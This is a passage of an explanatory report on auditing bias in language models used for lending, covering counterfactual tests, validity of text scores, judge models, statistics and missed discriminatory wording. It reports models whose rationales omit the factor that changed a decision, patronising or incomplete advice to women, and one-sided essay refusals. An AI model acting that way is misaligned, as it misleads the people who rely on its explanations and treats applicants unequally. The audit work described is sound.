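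These are selected cases with large differences, and the Microsoft researchers altered the counts slightly for confidentiality. The second model, a version of Qwen-7B trained to judge adverts, showed the opposite pattern. It gave the larger loan a relevance score of 0.930 for "females", 0.912 for "women" and 0.893 for "males". Swapping "women" for "females" changed the score about as much as swapping "women" for "males", so the difference may have little to do with gender.

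Wang and colleagues measured relevance rather than loan approval, but their experiment shows a limit of every text score. The advert was identical for men and women, so any score of its wording would be the same for both, even if a search engine then showed it mainly to men.

The newest of these audits, Havinga's *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), tested six decision models, which are language models that write no text. They return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as yes or no, and software acts on the most likely one. The audit covered 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, including loans. Five of the models gave women significantly more favourable answers, but the effect was small, at most 1.5 percentage points in the average probability of a yes.

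Changing a man to a woman changed the final answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. In all but one of those pairs, at least one of the two answers fell below a suggested confidence threshold. A lender that had a person review cases below that threshold would have reviewed at least one answer in nearly every changed pair. Havinga doesn't report the loan decisions separately, so they may differ from the overall pattern.

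### Why the direction differs between studies

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Only two of the studies, by Arcuschin and colleagues and by Havinga, found that changing just an applicant's gender significantly affected decisions, and the effects were mostly small advantages for women. The larger gaps against women come from Azime and colleagues' comparison of unmatched groups and from adverts that Wang and colleagues selected for their large differences.

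The advantage for women may come from training models to avoid discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues detected 22 gender effects across loans, hiring and university admissions, and all of them favoured women. They suggest that safety training may overcorrect, but they have no direct evidence for this. A proper test would compare a model before and after that training.

The choice of outcome can also change which group appears to be favored. In the American data, Gemma-2-9b-it approved women slightly more often than men overall but deserving women less often than deserving men. Cook and Kazinnik found a similar conflict for race. Given only a credit score and a stated race, Mistral recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants with poor credit but was more confident about approving them. A study of approvals and a study of prices could therefore report opposite biases in the same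 model.

The amount of information in the prompt can also reverse a result. In the same simple test, Command R recommended interest rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants. When the prompt included income, loan size and debt ratios, it recommended rates 23 basis points higher. Cook and Kazinnik studied only race, but a gender audit that uses one-line applications could be just as misleading about how a model treats full loan files.

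### Equal decisions, different internals

Conversely, a model can make equal decisions while its internal activations differ, as Tripathy and Buckmann found for race in their 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of applicants with names common among White Americans and 27.13% of those with names common among Black Americans. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with the White applicant approved in 12 and the Black applicant in 10. By a rough calculation, these figures rule out a gap of more than about one percentage point in either direction for this prompt.

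Inside the model, however, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer and nearly disappeared only in the last one. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, so the model was responding to more than a change of name. The average difference between the groups was at most about 1% of the size of the full set of activations, but further experiments showed that it could affect decisions under some conditions. The model seems to retain information about race that it doesn't normally use in this task.

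Tripathy and Buckmann then searched four layers for autoencoder features that explained the difference. They looked for features whose activation varied with race after adjusting for the applicants' finances, but the strongest candidates had no recognisable connection to race. The information about race may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may have been too small to isolate it.

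Either explanation is a problem for the bias ratio, which depends on finding features with a bias-related label. The ratio could be low even if the model had an internal difference by race that no single feature captured. A high ratio wouldn't show that the decisions were unfair either, since this model's decisions were equal despite the internal difference. The study covers only race, so it is unknown whether the same models treat gender this way.

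Equal decisions on one prompt also don't guarantee equal decisions on another. Llama-3.1-8B treated both groups of names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, but in the audit of reason codes, a model of the same name refused applications from minority areas more often. The prompts differed in several ways, including whether they contained a credit score, so a finding of fairness applies only to the task tested.

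### What a text score can say about a decision

A suspect remark in a rationale is stronger evidence of bias than a clean rationale is of fairness. If a model writes that Ms Keller's family commitments make her a poor risk, the lender has a specific reason to investigate. But she may still have received a different decision from an otherwise identical man even if the rationale cites only her debt-to-income ratio. When bias is unverbalized, by definition, even a perfect reader who saw both versions would find the factor cited in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, and a lender normally sees only one version.

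A text score may not show which group gets worse decisions. The study of persuasive messages found that models tend to write to women in a warmer, less businesslike tone, but the clearest tests of decisions show small advantages for women. An auditor who treated that tone as a sign of unfair refusals could look for them in the wrong group.

A lender should therefore test decisions first, using counterfactual pairs and checking interest rates as well as approvals. Once the lender knows which pairs received different outcomes, it can interpret the text. If the model approves Martin Keller and refuses Maria, the remark about family commitments may help explain why. If it refuses both and makes the remark only about Maria, her sex probably didn't change the outcome, but the lender still has a discriminatory sentence in her file.

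## How can we tell whether a text score measures bias?

A text score measures bias if it rises when a text is more biased and stays about the same when only something else changes. Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is named after. Nobody can observe bias directly, so a lender has to test a score by comparing it with trained readers' ratings, other scores and the decisions applicants receive. The lender can also change the text in ways that don't affect bias and check whether the score moves.

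### What the score is supposed to measure

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, the abstract thing of interest, from the procedure used to measure it. In one of their examples, from American health care, models were meant to find the patients who most needed extra help but instead predicted the cost of their care. Black and White patients with similar needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A lender would make the same kind of mistake if it used the number of mentions of women as a measure of bias.

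Jacobs and Wallach point out that an artist can have a low income but considerable wealth, so income is an imperfect measure of social position. The designers of a score for "income bias" should therefore specify whether it covers remarks about earnings, wealth or class.

Researchers often skip this step. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none at all. Thirty papers cited allocational harm, which occurs when a system distributes resources such as credit or jobs unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. According to *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024), those four studied how software infers people's occupations, in settings removed from real hiring.

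A lender can measure bias before researchers agree on how to define it. Psychologists study intelligence without an agreed definition, as van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), and researchers can study bias the same way if they state their assumptions. For credit memos, a lender might define gender bias as treating an applicant's sex, or an assumption based on it, as a reason to doubt repayment. Under that definition, the officer's note that Ms Keller had a second child is not biased, but the model's doubt about her family commitments arguably is.

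Even a valid bias score may only rank texts, so a score of 0.4 need not mean twice as much bias as 0.2. Van der Wal and colleagues compare such a score to a test that asks children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10!. A child who gets two right isn't twice as good at arithmetic as one who gets one right, and the test can't separate average pupils from weak ones, who would all score zero.

### Do trained readers agree with the score?

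The most direct check is to have people judge a sample of texts and compare their judgements with the scores. The readers must first agree with one another, which is difficult. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), 180 crowd workers judged whether documents were biased towards men, towards women or towards neither. They had detailed instructions and examples, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of the test questions wrong. Three workers judged each document, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.575).

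The formula for kappa is:

κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

For two readers, p is the share of texts on which they agree, and e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged texts at random at their usual rate. Suppose each reader flags 20 of 100 texts, and 12 of those are the same. They also agree on the 72 texts that neither flags, so p is 0.84. Their chance agreement, e, is 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

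Adjusting for chance matters most when bias is rare. If readers flag 1% of texts, a score that never flags anything agrees with them 99% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

Readers may find it easier to compare texts than to rate them. In *Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023), annotators saw four statements at a time and picked the most and the least negatively gender-biased. The study had 1,000 statements written by a GPT model and about 2,000 sets of four, so each statement appeared in about eight sets. A statement's score is usually the share of times readers chose it as most biased minus the share of times they chose it as least biased. A statement chosen as most biased five times and least biased once in eight sets would score 0.5. A lender could rank remarks from its own memos this way and check whether its text score for bias puts them in a similar order.

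The choice of readers also matters, because a refused applicant may notice an insult in the phrase "family commitments" where a compliance officer sees routine wording. Blodgett and colleagues recommend engaging with the people a system affects.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of memos is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it, with instructions on what to look for. They check this judge's labels against people's, usually on a small sample. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 150 responses, and the study compared the judge's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people. The judge came close to the human level on all three tasks. Human agreement is a sensible benchmark, since we can hardly expect a judge to match two people better than they match each other, but meeting it doesn't rule out an error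 that the judge and both people share.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared judge models with the majority labels of four people on 100 stories. The people agreed with each other to a similar degree on three questions, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.71, but the judges' accuracy varied more. Two judges matched the majority in 82% and 86% of stories on how the story distributed status between characters, but in only about 69% on who the main character was. Accuracy usually varied by three percentage points or less when the researchers repeated the test, so the judges consistently disagreed with the majority about the main character in nearly a third of stories.

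Consistent labels can easily seem valid even when they are wrong, because a model could make the same mistake every time. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) found that language models agreed with themselves across repeated runs more than human annotators agreed with one another. At a setting that reduces randomness, two of the three models were almost perfectly consistent.

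Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers have adopted language models as judges faster than they have tested them. These judges often depart from the prompt's definition of a criterion, and they mix criteria that should be separate. A judge scoring refusal letters for discrimination might therefore penalise a curt letter but not a warm, patronising one. The paper also warns that when people are unsure of their own labels, a judge's correlation with those labels can look higher than it should.

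A judge may also have the bias it is meant to detect, so *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) treats its judge's scores as rough indicators. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that human ratings generally rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. A lender that set its threshold using human ratings therefore couldn't assume the same threshold would work for the judge's scores.

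One remedy is to use several models as judges and send their disagreements to a person. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, had three models decide whether explanations endorsed a stereotype. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the majority verdict matched the final human label 75.9% of the time, and their verdict matched it 91.3% of the time when all three agreed.

### Do different scores agree?

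Two scores for gender bias should rank the same texts or models in roughly the same order. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this for a popular score based on word embeddings. The score measures whether words for men are closer to career words, and words for women closer to family words. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased and used them to build two kinds of application, one that worked out whom a pronoun referred to and one that detected hate speech. They then measured whether the applications' bias changed too. The embedding score had a moderately high correlation with the applications' bias in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

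Part of the mismatch came from using different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech. The choice of data can matter as much. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal score explained 57% of the variation in a model's bias on an occupation task when the researchers measured both on the same dataset, but 2.5% when they measured the internal score on a different one.

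All three studies used older technology, but the lesson applies to a lender that borrows a lexicon from research on reference letters. Even if the lexicon agreed with other measures on those letters, it may not agree with them on credit memos.

Agreement between two scores is also weak evidence if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. Two scores that both respond to the word "mother" will agree whether or not either detects prejudice.

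Van der Wal and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison that varies both the method and the construct. A lender could score memos for gender bias and for income bias, each with a word list and with a judge. The two gender scores should correlate more strongly than the gender and income scores from the same word list. If they don't, the scores mainly reflect the method. In the table of slogan scores, four lists with different themes gave almost identical ratios between groups, which is a warning sign of this problem.

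### Harmless changes and McNemar's test

A bias score shouldn't change just because a text is longer, covers a different topic or mentions the applicant's sex. A lender could test the effect of mentioning sex by scoring 1,000 harmless sentences and a second version of each that mentions sex, similar to the pairs suggested for the bias ratio.

Suppose the filter flags only the version that mentions sex in 30 pairs, and only the original in 12. In the other 958 pairs it treats both versions alike, so they don't show which way the change pushes the filter. If mentioning sex had no systematic effect, each of the 42 changed pairs would be like a coin toss. The expected number in each direction would be 21, with a standard deviation of √42 ÷ 2, or about 3.24. The observed 30 is 2.78 standard deviations above 21. Squaring that gives McNemar's statistic, which Arcuschin and colleagues used for loan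 decisions. Their formula gives the same result directly:

(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 7.7 or more about once in 180 tests, so this filter almost certainly reacts to the mention of sex.

The flag rate rose by 1.8 percentage points (18 in 1,000), with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1. The statistic doesn't measure the size of this rise. If the same 42 changes had occurred among 10,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 7.7, but the rise would be only 0.18 points. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 sentences came from ten templates, the evidence would be much weaker.

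A small model may also score low on bias because it can't follow the instructions and answers at random, as Van der Wal and colleagues note. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that some reward models, which rate another model's answers during training, avoided certain stereotypes while reinforcing others. An overall bias score could hide this because the opposing biases can cancel out. Stronger avoidance of stereotypes could also make a model less faithful to the context. In lending, such a model might leave out a relevant fact, such as Ms Keller's shorter hours, because it sounded stereotypical.

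### Many tests at once

A lender will want to test many harmless changes, such as adding a legal notice, mentioning children or replacing "refused" with "declined". With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the filter has no faults.

Arcuschin and colleagues correct for multiple tests by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 tests, each result needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which requires a McNemar statistic of about 9.1, so the result of 7.7 would no longer count as significant.

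The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any false alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, so only the first result is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

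When a lender tests its own filter, a significant result means a fault, so a strict correction for multiple tests favours the filter by making faults harder to detect. A lender could hide a real fault by adding a dozen unimportant tests. It should therefore name the most important tests in advance, including the one for mentions of sex, and correct only within that short list.

### Rewording and resampling

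A score that changes with every rewording is too noisy to use, even if it is right on average. Gan and colleagues tested eight recent models on 200 stereotypes, of which 20 concerned gender and 20 socioeconomic status. They asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of cases.

When the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, 6.3% of the answers changed, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. Changing the wording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7.5. Without the repeated prompts, they would have attributed all of the changes to wording.

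The task format also mattered. Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test and compared every pair of models. In nine of the 28 pairs, the model that looked less biased on one test looked more biased on another.

Auditors can reduce this noise without collecting more text. With 200 responses per model, a score based on a single prompt template differed from the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the 200 responses at random across templates cut the error to 1.9 points. A lender that can test only 200 memos should therefore vary the instructions instead of running one prompt on 200 applications. The average over all templates still comes from one benchmark, so a score close to that average is more repeatable but isn't shown to measure bias.

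It also matters whether a prompt describes one person or two. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning had little effect on bias when the model judged groups separately. When the model had to compare them, reasoning strengthened the bias and made the model's preferences more stable under rewording. Lenders normally assess one application at a time, so an audit should give the model Maria's and Martin's files in separate prompts.

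*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) found that bias measurements of generated text could contradict each other depending on the choice of prompts, metric, scoring tool and sampling method. A published score is hard to interpret without details of all four.

### Does the score predict unequal treatment?

For a lender, the most important test is whether models with worse scores also treat applicants less equally. Cyberey and colleagues ran such a test on ten open models, using hiring and essay grading instead of loans. Each model rated candidates. The researchers selected the highest-rated candidates, measured how selection rates differed between groups, and checked which bias scores predicted those differences.

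The most common score, the difference between the groups' average ratings, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the selection gap in hiring. An alternative, the rank-biserial correlation, reached 0.86. It pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate has the higher rating, minus the share in which the second group's candidate does.

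Comparing average ratings can miss a difference between groups. Suppose four men receive ratings of 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.77, and four women all receive 0.80. Both averages are 0.80. But the man has the higher rating in 12 of the 16 possible man-woman pairs and the woman in the other 4, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A lender with a cutoff of 0.805 would approve three of the men and none of the women.

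In essay grading, where the ratings were less skewed and had fewer outliers, the average gap performed much better, with a correlation of 0.89. The rank-biserial score's success is also less surprising because the researchers used the same ratings to select candidates. A memo's wording is less directly connected to the decision, so predicting bias in decisions from a score of that wording would be harder.

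Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested scores of gender stereotypes in generated text. They compared artificial tests, such as whether a male or a female word was likelier to follow "accountant is", with the realistic tasks of writing bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for English learners. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests but in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a score that works for marketing emails may not work for credit memos.

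Lum and colleagues said the study of reference letters for Kelly and Joseph came closest to their ideal of a realistic test. For lending, the equivalent would be a realistic set of applications. An auditor could run them through ten models, score the resulting memos, and measure each model's gap in approvals and interest rates between matched men and women. With only ten models, the correlation between score and gap would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared bias scores across five models, a sample size at which a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88.

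Van der Wal and colleagues suggest a second design, in which researchers deliberately make a model more biased and check whether the measure gives it a higher score. A lender could instruct a test model to distrust applicants with children and see whether the score of its memos rises. If the score does not change, it is unlikely to detect unintended bias.

### Error rates at scale

A filter that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a lender generates 100,000 texts a year and 1% of them are biased. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 biased texts, but it also wrongly flags 9,900 of the 99,000 unbiased ones. Only about 8% of the 10,800 flagged texts are biased.

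The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bias is. If 10% of the texts were biased, half the flags would be correct, but if half the texts were biased, 90% of the flags would be correct. Researchers often test classifiers on collections where the categories are about equally common, so a filter can perform far worse on a lender's files than its published accuracy suggests.

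Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The table gives three invented settings for the same 100,000 texts.

| Setting | Biased texts caught | Biased texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 980 | 20 | 29,700 | 3% |
| Middle threshold | 900 | 100 | 9,900 | 8% |
| High threshold | 600 | 400 | 990 | 38% |

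The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. The low threshold may be acceptable if a flag only means that someone spends three minutes reading a letter, but nearly 30,000 mistakes would be intolerable if a flag blocks the letter automatically.

The five loan sentences that Tatsat and Shater scored are too few to show which row of such a table their filter belongs in. The filter sorted all five correctly, but one that wrongly flags half of all harmless texts would still let both neutral sentences through one time in four. On the lender's files, that filter would wrongly flag 49,500 texts. To be 95% confident that a filter wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless texts, a lender would need to test it on about 300 of them without a single wrong flag. The lender would also need a separate set of biased texts to measure how many the filter misses. Neither set should include texts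 that the lender used to choose the threshold.

### The case for a crude filter

Even a filter whose flags are mostly wrong can be useful for triage, or deciding what people should read first. At the middle threshold, reviewers read 10,800 flagged texts and find 900 biased ones, compared with about 108 in a random sample of the same size. At three minutes per text, reading the flagged texts takes 540 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 5,000.

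*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) presents its bias detector as a fast first pass that guides closer analysis. A language model judge confirmed only 49% of the detector's flags overall and 61% of its gender flags, but the judge was slower, taking over half an hour for 1,902 samples.

The defence holds only if someone also checks the approved texts. At the middle threshold, the filter approves 89,200 texts, and 100 of them are biased. A random sample of 1,000 approved texts would contain about one biased text, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. Reviewers could therefore find nothing wrong for months while biased letters kept going out.

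Triage can also create the inequality it is meant to prevent. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 15% of harmless texts about women and 5% of those about men. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 10%, but harmless texts about women are held back three times as often. If review takes a week, women wait longer for their loans because the filter reacts to the word "she". A lender should measure false flags separately for men and women before using the filter.

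## What discriminatory language do the scores miss?

Bias scores miss discriminatory wording that sounds kind or contains none of the words they count. They may also miss a remark that is unfair only because another applicant with the same finances received a better one. Researchers have found most of these patterns in financial advice, not in credit memos, so this section uses invented sentences to show how each might look in a loan file.

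### Coded references to family

A search for "mother" or "female" would miss the sentence "The applicant may not return to full earnings after time away from work" because it has no gendered word. A lexicon that lists "family" would catch the doubt about Ms Keller's "family commitments" but not this version. The wording alone also doesn't show whether the sentence is discriminatory. It is a fair comment about anyone who has no work lined up, but if the file gives a return date and the model still writes the sentence only about women, it reflects an assumption about mothers.

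GPT-4o's advice to invented people in India contains similar coded references. In Mahajan's dataset, it told a man to consider part-time or freelance work to gain experience, and told the matching woman to look for freelance work "that can be done from home". The advice to the woman implies that something keeps her at home, although it mentions no husband or child. In the part of the dataset that varied caste, openly family-related words such as "husband", "parents" or "household" appeared in 15.0% of answers to women and 7.6% of answers to men. That count is rough, because "household" also appears in ordinary advice about budgets.

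### Polite doubt and patronising praise

A language model might generate the sentence "We would encourage the applicant to build some basic bookkeeping skills before borrowing" about a woman who has run a business for years and whose accounts are in order. The sentence implies, without evidence, that she lacks competence. Its toxicity score would be close to zero, and its sentiment score might even be positive because of the word "encourage".

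Mahajan gives an example of the same difference in level. GPT-4o advised a man to learn skills such as coding or data analysis, but advised the matching woman to focus on "basic literacy, numeracy, and digital skills". A keyword count would classify both as advice about learning. However, these examples are selected, and some point the other way. In one pair, only the man's answer suggested consulting a financial adviser.

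Praise can also imply low expectations, as in "She has done wonderfully to keep her little catering business afloat." Psychologists call this benevolent sexism, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes as an attitude that feels positive to the person who holds it but treats women as weaker, less competent and in need of men's protection. A sentiment classifier would rate the catering sentence as positive. Wan and Chang show a related failure with two biographies that clearly differed in how much initiative they attributed to the person. Word matching found no agentic or communal words in either, and a sentiment classifier labelled both "positive".

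A language model judge can do better, but it recognises benevolent sexism less reliably than open hostility. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) compared four models' labels for parliamentary texts with human labels, and all four models agreed less with the human labels on benevolent sexism than on hostile sexism. DeepSeek V3 had the highest agreement of the four on hostile sexism (kappa = 0.64) but the lowest on benevolent sexism (0.25), so a lender that chose its judge by how well it detected insults would have picked the weakest model for detecting patronising praise.

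It is less clear how often models patronise customers. In *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer also describe the advice for jobs associated with women as more simplified, but the difference they measured in patronising wording was small.

### Advice that protects too much

Word lists and tone classifiers miss steering towards a smaller loan when the wording is considerate, because they don't compare the amount a letter suggests with the amount the applicant requested. Ms Keller asked for $230,000, and her letter says, "To keep your repayments comfortable, we suggest starting with $150,000." If the letter to Martin, whose finances are identical, discusses the full amount, the lender is steering her towards a smaller loan.

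These studies didn't measure the size of a recommended loan, so the closest evidence comes from investment advice. Foltyn and Olsson found that models recommend a smaller share of equity funds when the prompt identifies the customer as a woman. Choukhmane and colleagues found the same, and their main results were similar for GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model than the one they mainly studied.

The pattern is less consistent for savings targets. In one of Mahajan's pairs, GPT-4o told the man to save at least 10% of his income and the woman to save a little each month, "even if it is just Rs. 100". In another, it suggested an emergency fund of six months' expenses for the man and three months' for the woman. The larger fund makes the man's advice the more cautious of the two.

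Models can also refuse to criticise one group in ways they will criticise another. For *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked five models for essays on why one group was better than another at something, and then swapped the groups. GPT-4 refused to explain why men were better than women at solving problems through innovation, but it wrote the essay that favoured women.

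An evaluator model scored each essay from −1 to 2. A score of 2 meant strong bias towards the group that the prompt favoured, 0 meant a neutral essay, and −1 meant that the essay took the other group's side. For two groups, A and B, the difference in treatment is

favouritism towards A = mean score when the prompt favours A − mean score when it favours B

If essays in favour of women average 1.0 and essays in favour of men average 0.6, the favouritism towards women is 0.4. All five models favoured women. The study's overall bias score is the variance of favouritism across groups, so zero means equal treatment.

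Jeung and colleagues then added "please do not rely on stereotypes" to the prompts. In the gender essays, the share of GPT-4o's responses that scored 2 or −1 fell from 58.9% to 30.2%, but its bias score rose from 0.155 to 0.241. Essays in favour of men and essays in favour of women both became more cautious, but the change was larger for men. An auditor who counted only blatantly biased texts would have recorded an improvement. The instruction also raised the bias score for socioeconomic status in all five models.

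Similar caution in a refusal letter could lead a model to tell Maria, "There are parts of your application that we would love to see develop further," while telling Martin that his debts are 43% of his income. Her letter would sound warmer but be less useful. The essays are only indirect evidence that this happens, because the prompts openly asked for a stereotype. Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly measures explicit bias.

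### The same figure, judged more harshly

Maria's memo might contain "A ratio of 43% leaves little room for error", and Martin's "At 43%, the ratio is manageable." Both statements concern a lawful factor, and either could be a reasonable judgement, so there is no basis for flagging Maria's memo when each memo is scored on its own.

Arcuschin and colleagues published a similar pair of loan decisions, on applications that differed in writing style. The applicant earned $197,930, had a credit score of 743 and wanted $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version, describing the purpose as "a significant red flag", and approved the formal version, describing the risk as "well within acceptable limits". Across 1,490 applications, it approved the formal versions 4.4 percentage points more often. But the rewriting also changed the content. The formal version mentions a holiday with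 the applicant's family, while the published excerpt of the casual one mentions only relaxing and having a good time.

Their gender example comes from university admissions and favours the woman. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a test score of 1130 as a "significant hurdle" for Christopher Taylor, but suggested that the same score might not fully reflect Christina Taylor's potential. An auditor could look for such differences in lending by extracting every figure and the judgement attached to it from a pair of memos, then comparing the judgements.

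### Prejudice triggered by dialect

The way an applicant writes can lead the model to judge them more harshly. For example, a file might contain the message "I been paying my rent on time for six years", and the model might write that "the applicant's explanation lacks clarity". The remark names no group, so the problem would become visible only if the model were given the same message in standard English and did not call it unclear.

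*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that Hofmann and colleagues found this kind of prejudice about race in earlier models. The models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named them, but judged writers negatively when only the dialect of a text implied their race. The contrast was especially strong in models that had learned from human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An audit that relied on stated race could therefore have made these models look fair.

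Later results don't all follow this pattern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) measured which stereotypical traits models associated with tweets that expressed the same intent in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The bias grew when a model judged the two versions side by side, and naming the dialects made it worse. Further training to treat matched versions alike reduced the average gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side judgements.

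Stated race also has mixed effects in finance. Choukhmane and colleagues found that race labels left GPT-5.2's investment advice essentially unchanged. In an audit by Bowen and colleagues, however, GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions changed more in response to a stated race than to a name. Auditors should therefore test labels and writing style separately.

*Dialect vs Demographics* points to causes at several stages of training. Filters remove much African American language from training data, so it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models also tend to prefer other varieties of English.

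This research concerns race, not gender or income. In lending, the closest evidence comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that some models favoured applications written in fluent English. However, they tested this by inserting grammatical errors, and a dialect has its own consistent grammar, so the finding may not apply to dialects.

### What only one applicant learns

Suppose Martin's letter says, "You can reapply once your monthly payments fall below $1,930," but Maria's leaves this sentence out. Maria doesn't get the most useful information, and no score based on the words in her letter can detect the omission. A refusal code of "Other" similarly omits the reason for the refusal, and Agarwal and colleagues found that some models used it more often for minority neighbourhoods.

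In one of Mahajan's pairs, GPT-4o suggested that the man rent out any unused property and gave the woman no property advice. In another, it advised only the woman to gain skills that would raise her income. Omissions in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, even though individual customers still receive less information. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* found this pattern in answers to about 870 questions based on real posts about money, jobs, education and health. The amount of information in answers to men and women differed substantially for most individual questions, but not significantly for any of the four subjects as a whole.

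The study's remedy was to write an answer for each gender and merge them. In 78% of cases, the merged answer contained more information than either original. A lender could do the same with letters, although merging might also preserve the stereotypes in both versions. A simpler option would be a checklist that requires every refusal letter to state the main reason, the figure behind it and what would have to change.

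### Harmless sentences that a score may flag

The opposite error occurs when a score reacts to words without regard to how the sentence uses them.

| Sentence in the file | What could trigger a flag | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "The broker wrote that 'women default more often', which breaches our policy." | The stereotype | It quotes the claim to reject it |
| "Her maternity leave does not reduce the income we can count." | "Maternity" close to "reduce" | It denies any effect |
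| "Sex and marital status played no part in this assessment." | The names of two prohibited bases | It is a compliance note |
| "Income is too low to cover the payments." | "Low" and "income" | It states a lawful reason |

Even a language model judge can misclassify a mention of a related topic as a stated reason. Arcuschin and colleagues' method missed six of the hidden preferences they had planted in a model because the judge, GPT-5 mini, misclassified related terms in legitimate financial reasoning as a statement of the preference.

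A lender could exempt standard disclaimers from its filter, but it should exempt only the disclaimer itself, not the whole memo. A model can write that sex played no part and then raise doubts about the applicant's family commitments in the next line.

### Combined groups, non-binary applicants and other languages

Separate checks for gender and income can both miss unfair treatment of low-income women. Suppose a model writes "unstable income" in 30% of memos about low-income women and high-income men, and in 10% of memos about low-income men and high-income women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 20% for women, men, low earners and high earners, so the difference appears only when all four groups are compared.

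Narrowing one gap can also widen another. When Wan and Chang told ChatGPT to avoid bias in reference letters, its gender score fell from 43.56 to 3.15, but its score for combinations of gender and race rose from 32.16 to 62.79. An auditor who measured only gender would have missed that increase.

A small gender gap within a disadvantaged group can be misleading too. Mahajan compared GPT-4o's estimates of people's resources after they followed its advice. The median estimate was 25% higher for men than for women in the General category, which covers castes outside India's officially disadvantaged groups, but only 6.7% higher among Scheduled Castes. However, estimates for Scheduled Caste people of both sexes averaged about 114,000 rupees lower than those for the General category after adjustment for other characteristics, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that Scheduled Caste women did well.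 These results concern race and caste, so they support testing combinations of characteristics but don't show how models write about low-income women who apply for loans.

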